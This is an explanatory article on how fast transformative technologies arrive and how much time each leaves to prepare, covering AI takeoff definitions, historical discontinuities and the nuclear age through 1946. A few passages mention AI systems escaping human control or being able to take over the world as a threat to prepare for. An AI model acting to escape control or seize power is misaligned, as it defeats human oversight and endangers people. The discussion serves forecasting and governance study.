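# Gradual and explosive arrival of transformative technologies, and the time each leaves to prepare

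## What do gradual and explosive arrival mean?

A transformative technology changes how a whole society produces, fights, governs or lives, as farming, the printing press, the atomic bomb and the internet did. Farming took thousands of years to spread across the world, while less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the destruction of Hiroshima. Laws, treaties and public debate usually take years, so the speed at which a technology arrives affects how much a society can do beforehand.

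In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the AI progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. The group, which includes academics as well as researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and years of advances happen in months or less.

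Roughly, an arrival is gradual if a society meets the technology in stages over decades, and explosive if most of the change happens within a few years or less. But each word covers several facts that can occur separately, and many arguments about AI have gone wrong by assuming they always occur together.

### Four dates in a technology's life

The first credible warning comes when informed people have good evidence that a technology is coming and roughly what it could do. The first working capability comes when somebody makes it work, whatever the expense. Wide use comes when many people, firms or states have it. The fourth date is the point after which a response would be too late to work. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among users once it exists, and the adoption lag is the number of years between its invention and its arrival in a particular country.

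The last date, after which it is too late to respond, has no fixed place among the others because it depends on the response. Anyone who hoped to prevent the atomic bomb altogether had until 1945, and anyone who hoped to keep it out of great-power rivalry had slightly longer. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI, proposals for international control got a serious hearing between 1944 and 1951. The Soviet Union, however, had tested its own weapon by 1949. Keeping the bomb away from dozens of smaller states was still possible in 1968, when governments signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

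Even a credible warning can also be of limited use. In *Technological revolutions*, Bostrom (2007) argues that ethical judgement is hard at the start of such a revolution because nobody can predict the long-term effects, the role of human choices is unclear, and the revolution may change the culture in which people make those judgements. A related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology is easy to control while its effects are unknown but hard to control by the time people know them.

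In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous AI capability, or its first appearance in the most advanced models, and its wide availability. The buffer exists because training the best model of the day costs more each year, while matching any fixed level of performance gets rapidly cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. She took that as a clear enough forecast to say that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

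Toner's buffer applies well to misuse by criminals and terrorists, because most of that harm would come only after the capability spreads. She does not extend it to AI systems that escape human control. That seems right, because the damage could begin inside the company that has the first working system, even if the system is never widely used.

### Soon, fast and sudden

When a technology arrives, how fast it then improves, and whether it improves smoothly or in jumps are separate questions. Writers on AI have often conflated them when discussing "takeoff", the transition from AI that does a modest share of human intellectual work to AI that far exceeds people.

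Some definitions classify takeoffs by how long they last. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* attributes to Bostrom a scheme in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days and a moderate one lasts months or years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the current rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster world growth than any in living memory. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people had come to use "slow" to mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff, it argues, might well take less calendar time than a jumpy one, because AI would be helping with AI development throughout. One commenter there observed that "slow" means more than ten years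 to one person and more than six months to another, and recommended dropping the word and instead naming a start and an end and saying how much time might pass between them.

Another commenter gave an example that shows why the properties should be kept separate. Someone in 2000 could predict, without contradiction, that AI would go from transformative to far beyond human ability in about a year, shortly before 2029, with no jumps along the way. The predicted change is distant, fast and smooth.

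People can also agree about how soon and disagree about how fast. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On one view, AI improves itself beyond recognition within months and then delivers centuries' worth of physical technology in months, weeks or even days. A more cautious camp thinks that factories and chip production must also be automated before the loop of self-improvement is complete, which still leads to an unrecognisable world within years. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or keep its present pace. People in all three groups can accept the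 2028 date, but they will want very different laws.

Almost any advance looks like a jump up close, so the term needs a definition. A widely used one comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work). It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a battery's capacity has been rising by 2 units a year and one invention adds 20, that is a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts finds a jump of a little over five years in computer chess ratings in 2007. The group excludes cases where a measure goes from zero to something. Otherwise, the first scooter of a new model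 would count as an infinitely large jump in the number of such scooters, even though it is unimportant.

On this definition smooth growth can be ferociously fast. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists like:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of an AI system, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further growth. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is one half, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that capability climbs towards infinity as a definite date approaches.

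In an invented example, r is 2 and A starts at 1, growing at first by 10 per cent a year. A reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine, 100 about eleven months later, and 1,000 about a month after that. An exponential that began at the same rate would by then have reached 2.7. The hyperbola has no jumps, and somebody who watched its first five years would have called it gradual. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Something will stop the growth first, but the curve may still fit over a huge range of capability before then. AI Impacts similarly says that each step of a feedback loop in AI would be only a little faster than the last, so there would strictly be no discontinuity, though the process might look discontinuous from the outside.

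How sudden an arrival is depends on what one measures. In Cotra's fast scenario, the abilities of AI systems rise rapidly but smoothly for years, while physical technology barely changes and then advances very quickly. Most people would see an abrupt change, even though engineers inside an AI company would have seen rapid, continuous progress.

A technology that arrives in a jump can also spread very slowly, and nuclear weapons are the standard example. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten states that have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, gave up its arsenal. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because material was scarce and governments were determined to stop the spread. More ordinary products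 spread gradually because people have little reason to hurry. In AI Impacts' example, a new audio player costs next to nothing to copy, but everyone already has one that is only slightly worse.

### The preparation window and the response time

The preparation window is the time from the first credible warning to the point after which a response comes too late. The response time runs from the same warning until a rule, agreement or defence works in practice, so a bill still before parliament or an unenforced treaty does not count. The window minus the response time is the time to spare or, if negative, the shortfall.

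Suppose a working response to a technology takes five years. If the window is 20 years, society has 15 to spare, which leaves time to hold inquiries and to repeal a bad law if it passes one. If the window is 18 months, the response will be three and a half years late. Working harder after the warning would help only if it cut five years of work to a year and a half. Otherwise, the work must have begun at least three and a half years before the warning, so someone must have funded it while the danger still looked speculative.

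The long window doesn't guarantee that a government will be ready, either. If the government in the 20-year case ignores the warning for 16 years before starting its five years of work, it finishes a year late. Scholars of regulation use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than law and oversight. Slow lawmaking can cause this gap as easily as fast technological change.

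The speed, smoothness and nearness of a technology's arrival all affect the preparation window, but they don't determine its length. A technology that is 30 years away and arrives in a week leaves a long window if the warning comes early and people believe it, while a smooth and fairly slow improvement leaves a short one if nobody recognises the danger until near the end. For this reason, one participant in the discussion of "slow" takeoff prefers to measure the time from "wakeup", when senior government people first take very advanced AI seriously, to the first set of AI systems that could take over the world if they wanted to. This period is close to a preparation window for one danger, but it starts later, since officials may not take AI seriously until years after the first credible warning. Its end is also vague because it depends on how well institutions could fight back.

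Both the buffer and the response time can change. Toner would lengthen the buffer at the start, with better forecasts of specific dangerous capabilities, and at the end, by delaying their open availability. Response times may also shrink because AI can speed up defences, though it will speed up some more than others. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence have a chance of keeping pace with each other in computer security, because both are largely digital. Keeping pace is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person.

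Chan and colleagues say that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, and would come too late if work on them started only once the capability had arrived. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI arrives, are feasible only before it arrives. The abstract of the full paper raises the possibility of a century's technological progress within a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. The arithmetic above would then be too optimistic, because it assumes one technology and one response. A legislature that could barely respond within one 18-month window may face several at once.

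### Why nuclear, biological and computing technologies

Most attempts to judge how much time AI will leave to prepare rely on the same few precedents. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering largely because influential people were already proposing to draw on how societies had governed them when governing AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others wanted the openness of the early internet, and still others wanted a moratorium like the one geneticists adopted in the 1970s.

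People compare AI to nuclear weapons because of the scale of the harm nuclear weapons could do, the scientific breakthrough that produced them and the rivalry between states that followed. The nuclear age is only one case, but it can show how governments behave when a single advance frightens all of them. It is a poor guide to how AI will spread. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. AI is developing rather like this, unlike nuclear technology. Hatz lists other differences noted in the literature: AI is software, private firms lead it, it moves faster, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the risk. She thinks the comparison is still worth making because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

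Genetic engineering is a rarer case, in which the researchers themselves raised the alarm and stopped certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. This shows that a response can come before any disaster. But those researchers were a relatively small community that broadly agreed on the dangers, and Vermeer finds no such agreement about AI. Their work also involved cell cultures and, later, human subjects, which inspectors can find and which existing law already covered.

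Computing is the most similar technology in substance, because its products are also code that anyone can copy. It provides the best evidence of how such products spread and how hard they are to withdraw. The US government, for example, tried to restrict open-source encryption software and failed. Computing is weaker evidence of how societies respond to mortal danger. The internet's designers worried about privacy and information security almost from the beginning, but hardly anyone foresaw a threat to human safety, so for decades societies had little warning of that kind to respond to.

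## How often has technology advanced in sudden jumps?

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a technology that arrived all at once, but one case doesn't show how common such arrivals are. Researchers at AI Impacts spent several years looking for others. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports what they found in 37 technological trends, from building heights to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

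### How AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts began its investigation with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from people answering a bounty, and others from a web search for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. At each new data point, they fitted a trend to the earlier data, nearly always a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years the new gain would have taken at the earlier rate. They then subtracted the years that had actually passed.

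Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate but took five years, so the machine is a 95-year discontinuity. Because the method subtracts the time elapsed, it registers no discontinuity if a field stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress in an afternoon, even though that advance is sudden.

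AI Impacts called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend rather than a stray point in a messy one. This judgement matters because the formula alone ranks Columbus's second voyage as the largest jump in the speed of Atlantic travel, at 1,465 years. AI Impacts attributes that jump to factors such as chance, a more experienced crew and the fact that Columbus was intentionally returning to land he had already reached.

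Ten events were both large and robust. AI Impacts (2015) calculated the sizes below, in years.

| Year | Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 100 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
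| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a human-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A copper-oxide ceramic | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

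Grace lists five more clear jumps of 10 to 100 years: the iron-hulled warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, some pellets fired into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, and often a hundred, but the trends were so short, sparse or erratic that Grace did not find them remarkable. So about three quarters of all the departures come from trends too unclear to judge.

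The list of sudden jumps includes some inventions of little importance and omits some that mattered a great deal. It has the atomic bomb and the telegraph, but also a ship that lost money and a gun that the Germans built to frighten Parisians. Penicillin is missing because American deaths from syphilis showed no jump of even ten years' progress when it arrived. The drug before it was already effective enough to be nicknamed the "magic bullet". The printing press is also missing. Its clearest effect was to speed up the growth of book production, cutting the doubling time from 104 years to 43.

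### The nuclear calculation

An explosive can be rated by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match the effect of one kilogram of it. On that scale, the best explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 in roughly a thousand years. Fat Man, the bomb that American forces dropped on Nagasaki, rated about 4,500.

Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so each took something like 500 to 600 years. The bomb then added, in one step:

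log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings

At 550 years each, that comes to about 6,100 years of progress. Grace (2015) estimated about 6,000, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later gave about 7,000. The size of the jump depends on how the earlier trend is measured, though each method here gives thousands of years or more. Fitting a straight line to the same figures gives about three million years. Using only the century before 1945, when AI Impacts estimates that conventional explosives improved by 20 per cent, gives roughly 4,200.

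The nuclear bomb was unusual for the speed of its improvement rather than the size. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of solar panels per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. That is slightly more than the bomb's 2,250-fold improvement on the best chemical explosive, but it took 57 years.

The atomic bomb did not clearly make explosions cheaper. AI Impacts puts TNT at about $10,500 a ton in 2014 dollars, and ammonium nitrate at about $5,600 for the same explosive energy. The first nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with the research and factories included. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb, and there are too few old prices to draw a trend. Still, a planner who tracked only the price of destruction would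 have seen no obvious jump in 1945, even though one aircraft could now carry far more destructive power.

### Why jumps happen

Nuclear weapons exploited a new physical phenomenon, releasing energy by splitting atomic nuclei rather than by rearranging atoms as chemical explosives do. Grace (2015) notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear energy sources are typically about a hundred thousand times more energy-dense than chemical ones, with nothing in between. The weakest nuclear source in her table holds thousands of times more energy per kilogram than the strongest chemical one.

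Superconductors also advanced in a sudden jump. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers discovered a new class of superconducting ceramics, and within a year one of these materials was superconducting at over 90 kelvin.

But a new phenomenon doesn't have to produce a jump. Jet engines can push a car much faster than pistons can, yet the first jet cars to overtake piston cars were only a little faster. The speed record then began rising by 164 miles per hour a year, up from 1.8.

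Grace guesses that explosives behaved differently because a weak atomic bomb was not possible. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of uranium or plutonium, so even the worst working bomb was enormously powerful. A commenter objected that very weak nuclear devices are possible, and that the United States later built one with the force of ten tons of TNT. The reply was that such a device may still be powerful for its weight, which is what was being measured. AI Impacts' case study attributes the jump to the energy gap, not directly to the chain reaction. The two explanations seem compatible, since the gap accounts for the size of the jump and the critical mass helps explain why no weak versions came first.

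Concentrated spending also contributed. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, partly because the government paid extra for speed during the war. Grace suspects that the spending and the power of the weapon were connected. If nuclear weapons come only in a powerful form, a government may find it worth paying for a powerful one straight away.

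In other cases, increased spending may explain nearly all of the jump. The Paris Gun threw a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. Such a gun may already have been feasible for some time. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, so earlier armies had little reason to want one.

### Thresholds, and jumps that someone could have forecast

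Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and liners had been getting a little faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving more quickly, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first machine had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the record liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Instead, the record reflected sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed all at once when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at 106 knots (122 miles per hour), about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Speed and range had both improved in steps, but the record jumped because aircraft speed could not affect it until an aeroplane had enough range to cross.

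With ballistic missiles the connection is tighter still, because speed determines range. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the farthest it can travel is

R = v² / g

where v is its speed when the engines stop and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing this works out at roughly 7,000 knots over the ground. A slower missile does not cross the ocean slowly; it falls in. The first one to reach another continent therefore had to beat aircraft by a huge margin. The Soviet Union successfully tested its R-7 in August 1957, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years. The speed is uncertain, but the jump must have exceeded 100 years, because a missile slow enough to avoid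 that would have come down within 300 kilometres.

Grace argues that someone watching the right trends could plausibly have predicted the jump in Atlantic crossing speeds. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a formula gives the speed a rocket needs to reach another continent. Extending the rocket trend to that speed gives a rough date for the jump, which could not be predicted from the chart of Atlantic crossings. She is arguing with hindsight, and cites nobody who made the forecast. But if she is right, there can still be a long time to prepare for a jump in the measure people care about, provided someone is tracking the underlying measure. The atomic bomb was harder to foresee, because no trend in explosives led to it and physicists mostly did not think it plausible until about 1939.

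### How much depends on the method

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship the *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship then afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compared it with British warships because no full history of ship sizes was available. If the warships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. But their growth looks more like a hyperbola, and measured against that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

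The smaller figure is weak evidence that the jump was small, because the hyperbola for cargo capacity reaches infinity in about 1869. Measured against that curve, no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early, whatever its size. The curve also soon stopped fitting, since on many measures some forty years passed before anyone built a bigger ship. The *Great Eastern* itself was a financial failure. It was clearly a leap, but the figure of 400 years depends as much on the choice of an exponential trend as on the ship.

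Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the same ship about 40 years ahead in length, but this counts the years until a longer ship appeared in 1899, not the years the earlier rate of progress would have taken to reach that length. His estimate for journeys around the world also depends on how progress is measured. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress means hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally. We also can't assume that exponential trends are the right default. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, which compared forecasting models on 25 technologies, found that Moore's law, the steady doubling seen in computer chips, does not hold for all technologies even within a single market.

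Selecting the cases is a bigger problem in estimating a base rate than choosing the curve. AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32 per cent of the trends it studied, but it had searched for cases with jumps. For a later survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each and used his own judgement. He thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He put 12 of the 50, or 24 per cent, in the "big" class, including aviation, printing and radar. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

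Sempere admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his technologies, which allows a small check. He had marked seven as plausibly big jumps and the eighth as a maybe, and AI Impacts had found three to be discontinuous. That is close to his guess of a third, though eight cases are too few to settle much. He also thinks AI Impacts' stricter test rejects real jumps that lack good data, such as the fall in book prices after printing.

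One commenter on the survey thought the idea of continuity was almost useless, because with enough searching someone can find a variable that rose smoothly even through events that took people by surprise, such as the Industrial Revolution or the coronavirus pandemic. The commenter proposed asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and the way they make decisions, for example whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not searched for smooth variables. He counted radar as a jump even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and German submarines became so much less effective.

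The commenter has a point about preparation, because a smooth curve that only a few specialists follow gives nobody else any warning. Counting jumps still helps forecasters judge how far to trust a trend line, but the frequency of jumps varies with the type of measure. In AI Impacts' data, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The three measures closest to overall value, including costs, had none, though three is a very small sample. Competition may be part of the reason. Between 1841 and 1909, while liners raced for a speed title, the Atlantic speed record had only one jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

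Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and they found mostly steady trends. They modelled 53 technologies with the equation

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the technology's usual yearly change and n is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. The two researchers then pretended not to know the future, forecast each technology from its earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened. Trends did sometimes break, but not so badly or so often as to make forecasting pointless. Their data could easily have missed a very rare jump, however. Many of the series are only 15 or 20 points long, so if large jumps come once in a thousand years, all 53 together would contain about one.

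### What base rate survives

AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps happened at a rate of about 0.1 per cent per trend per year, or roughly once in a thousand years. Given how the group chose its cases, this rate is better read as a ceiling for similar trends than as an average. In Sempere's survey, roughly one in ten technologies ever jump, and those that do have about a 1 per cent chance of jumping each year, which multiplies to the same rate. The agreement is partly luck, because Sempere counts from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whereas some of AI Impacts' trends run for thousands of years.

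Sempere's range of 8 to 24 per cent is the best estimate available of the chance that a technology will make a big jump at some point in its history, because he did not choose his cases for their jumps. But the range rests on his own quick judgements. He raised his estimate of a large, robust jump to about 30 per cent for AI, though he did not claim a principled method for doing so, and he noted that such odds might apply only while humans are doing the research.

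If the chance of a large jump in a particular measure is 0.1 per cent a year, its trend will very probably continue in any given year. But someone tracking a hundred unrelated measures might see a large jump about once a decade. Large, robust jumps were rare in AI Impacts' trends, but on average they accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress.

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a first jump is a reason to expect more fast progress and to stop relying on the old trend.

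A sudden jump may still leave a little time to act, because first versions are usually poor. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks, and Alcock and Brown's first nonstop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The clearest exception among AI Impacts' cases is the atomic bomb, which American forces used on a city three weeks after its first test.

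## How much time was there to prepare for nuclear weapons?

The atomic bomb was the largest clear jump in AI Impacts' survey, but physicists knew for more than six years before it was used that such a weapon might be possible. Almost everyone else learned of it on 6 August 1945, after an American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima.

### From fission to Hiroshima

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. One neutron would strike an atom and free two or more neutrons, each of which would strike another atom, and so on, until the reaction had released enormous energy. He saw at once that this could make a bomb, but he did not know which element would sustain the reaction. In 1936 he gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

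In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons split uranium. The news became public in January 1939. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that within about a week, three other physicists independently saw that a chain reaction might follow. Szilard begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but a team in Paris published, and by 22 April *Nature* had reported that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later, the *New York Times* reported that huge explosions might be possible.

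The public got one early warning before the research became secret. Szilard persuaded American physicists to hold back important results, and the US government later stopped such publications systematically. Ordinary readers had no reason to notice that well-known names had vanished from the journals, but Soviet physicists noticed in 1940 and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

In 1939, an atomic bomb seemed conceivable but impractical. The first published estimate of the uranium needed was 44 tons, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons back. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory. In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, worked out that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, might be enough. Their estimate was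 too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than twice what it needed), but it made the weapon look practical. A British government committee agreed in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. Experts therefore had six and a half years' notice that a bomb was conceivable, but only four to five and a half years' notice that anyone could build one.

The United States was slow to act on it. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to prepare, and Roosevelt set up a committee. The committee spent about $15 million in three years, and its chairman filed the British findings away without showing them to his scientists. The large programme began only in September 1942, under General Leslie Groves. It spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The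 United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later.

Political preparation took up roughly the last of the six and a half years of warning, and only a handful of people took part. Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the physicists not to discuss it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, date the first proposals for international control to 1944. Bohr met Churchill that May and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Churchill refused. Historians differ about Roosevelt. Ord thinks Bohr convinced him, while Zaidi and Dafoe think Bohr mainly left him wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. In September, Bush and a colleague advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could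 catch up within four years.

### The Franck Report

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the main reason many of the scientists had given for building the bomb. Seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to Stimson about what would come next. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes, Szilard and colleagues, 1945) forecast that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. It said that within ten years some of them might have bombs weighing less than a ton that could each destroy more than ten square miles of a city.

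The Franck Report rejected the obvious ways of staying safe without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail because British, French and Soviet scientists already knew the physics. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and very probably had some. A bigger arsenal would not help much, since a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The only other protection the report identified was scattering American industry and big-city residents across the country, which might use up all of America's head start.

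That left international control, which they thought could work in two ways. Governments could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, although this would also rule out nuclear power. Or they could allow unlimited production and keep exact accounts of every pound of uranium mined. Either system would need real inspection as well as a signed agreement.

Their advice on Japan followed from this. If the United States used the bomb on a city without warning, it would struggle to persuade anyone that it could be trusted to give the weapon up. They advised first demonstrating it to the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If control looked hopeless, they thought the case for using the bomb early was even weaker, because the first explosion would start the race and each month of delay would lengthen the American lead. They acknowledged arguments against delay,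 namely that rivals might already know about the project and that hiding a finished bomb might breed more mistrust.

The report had almost no chance of changing the decision. The committee advising on the bomb's use had settled on 1 June that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning. The Chicago scientists finished their report on 11 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took it to Washington the next day, where an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the seven scientists had ignored the lives the bomb might save. He also thought that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. On 16 June a panel of four leading physicists,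 including Compton, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report. A censored version became public in May 1946.

The forecast was very accurate. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. Groves, who had access to far more secret information, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years.

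### The plans for international control

Within months of Hiroshima, ideas that a few officials had shared in secret became government policy. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, led work on an American proposal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied most of the technical ideas.

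The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would not work, and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Cheating would be easier to spot, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation, whatever its owners intended. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. National power stations would run on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would make useless in weapons by mixing in another form of the same element. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

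Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats this as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe count several, including a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step and a larger role for private mining companies. The survey was important because it would have let the United States learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw having given up very little.

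Under Baruch's plan, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes it, the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build a bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Every state would renounce nuclear weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, talks about enforcement would follow, and the veto would stay. Each government was asking the other to disarm or reveal its nuclear work first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two pieces of information to bargain with, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch wanted both before deciding whether to go ahead.

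Much of the public argument was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. If a great power broke the agreement, the only serious sanction would have been war, and no UN vote could have prevented or guaranteed a war. On 31 December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had no chance of being adopted because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

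### Secrecy, opinion and insincere support

The secrecy that had protected the bomb also harmed American policy. Groves's forecast of a twenty-year monopoly rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so outsiders could not check his reasoning. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Szilard and others from making the case that the Soviets would have a bomb much sooner. Even the armed forces didn't know how many bombs the country had. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, although the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

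Meanwhile the secrecy had failed to keep the work from the Soviet Union, by now its main target. A Soviet agent in London had passed on a summary of the British findings in September 1941, about two months after they were completed, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied detailed designs from Los Alamos. Ord reports the common estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

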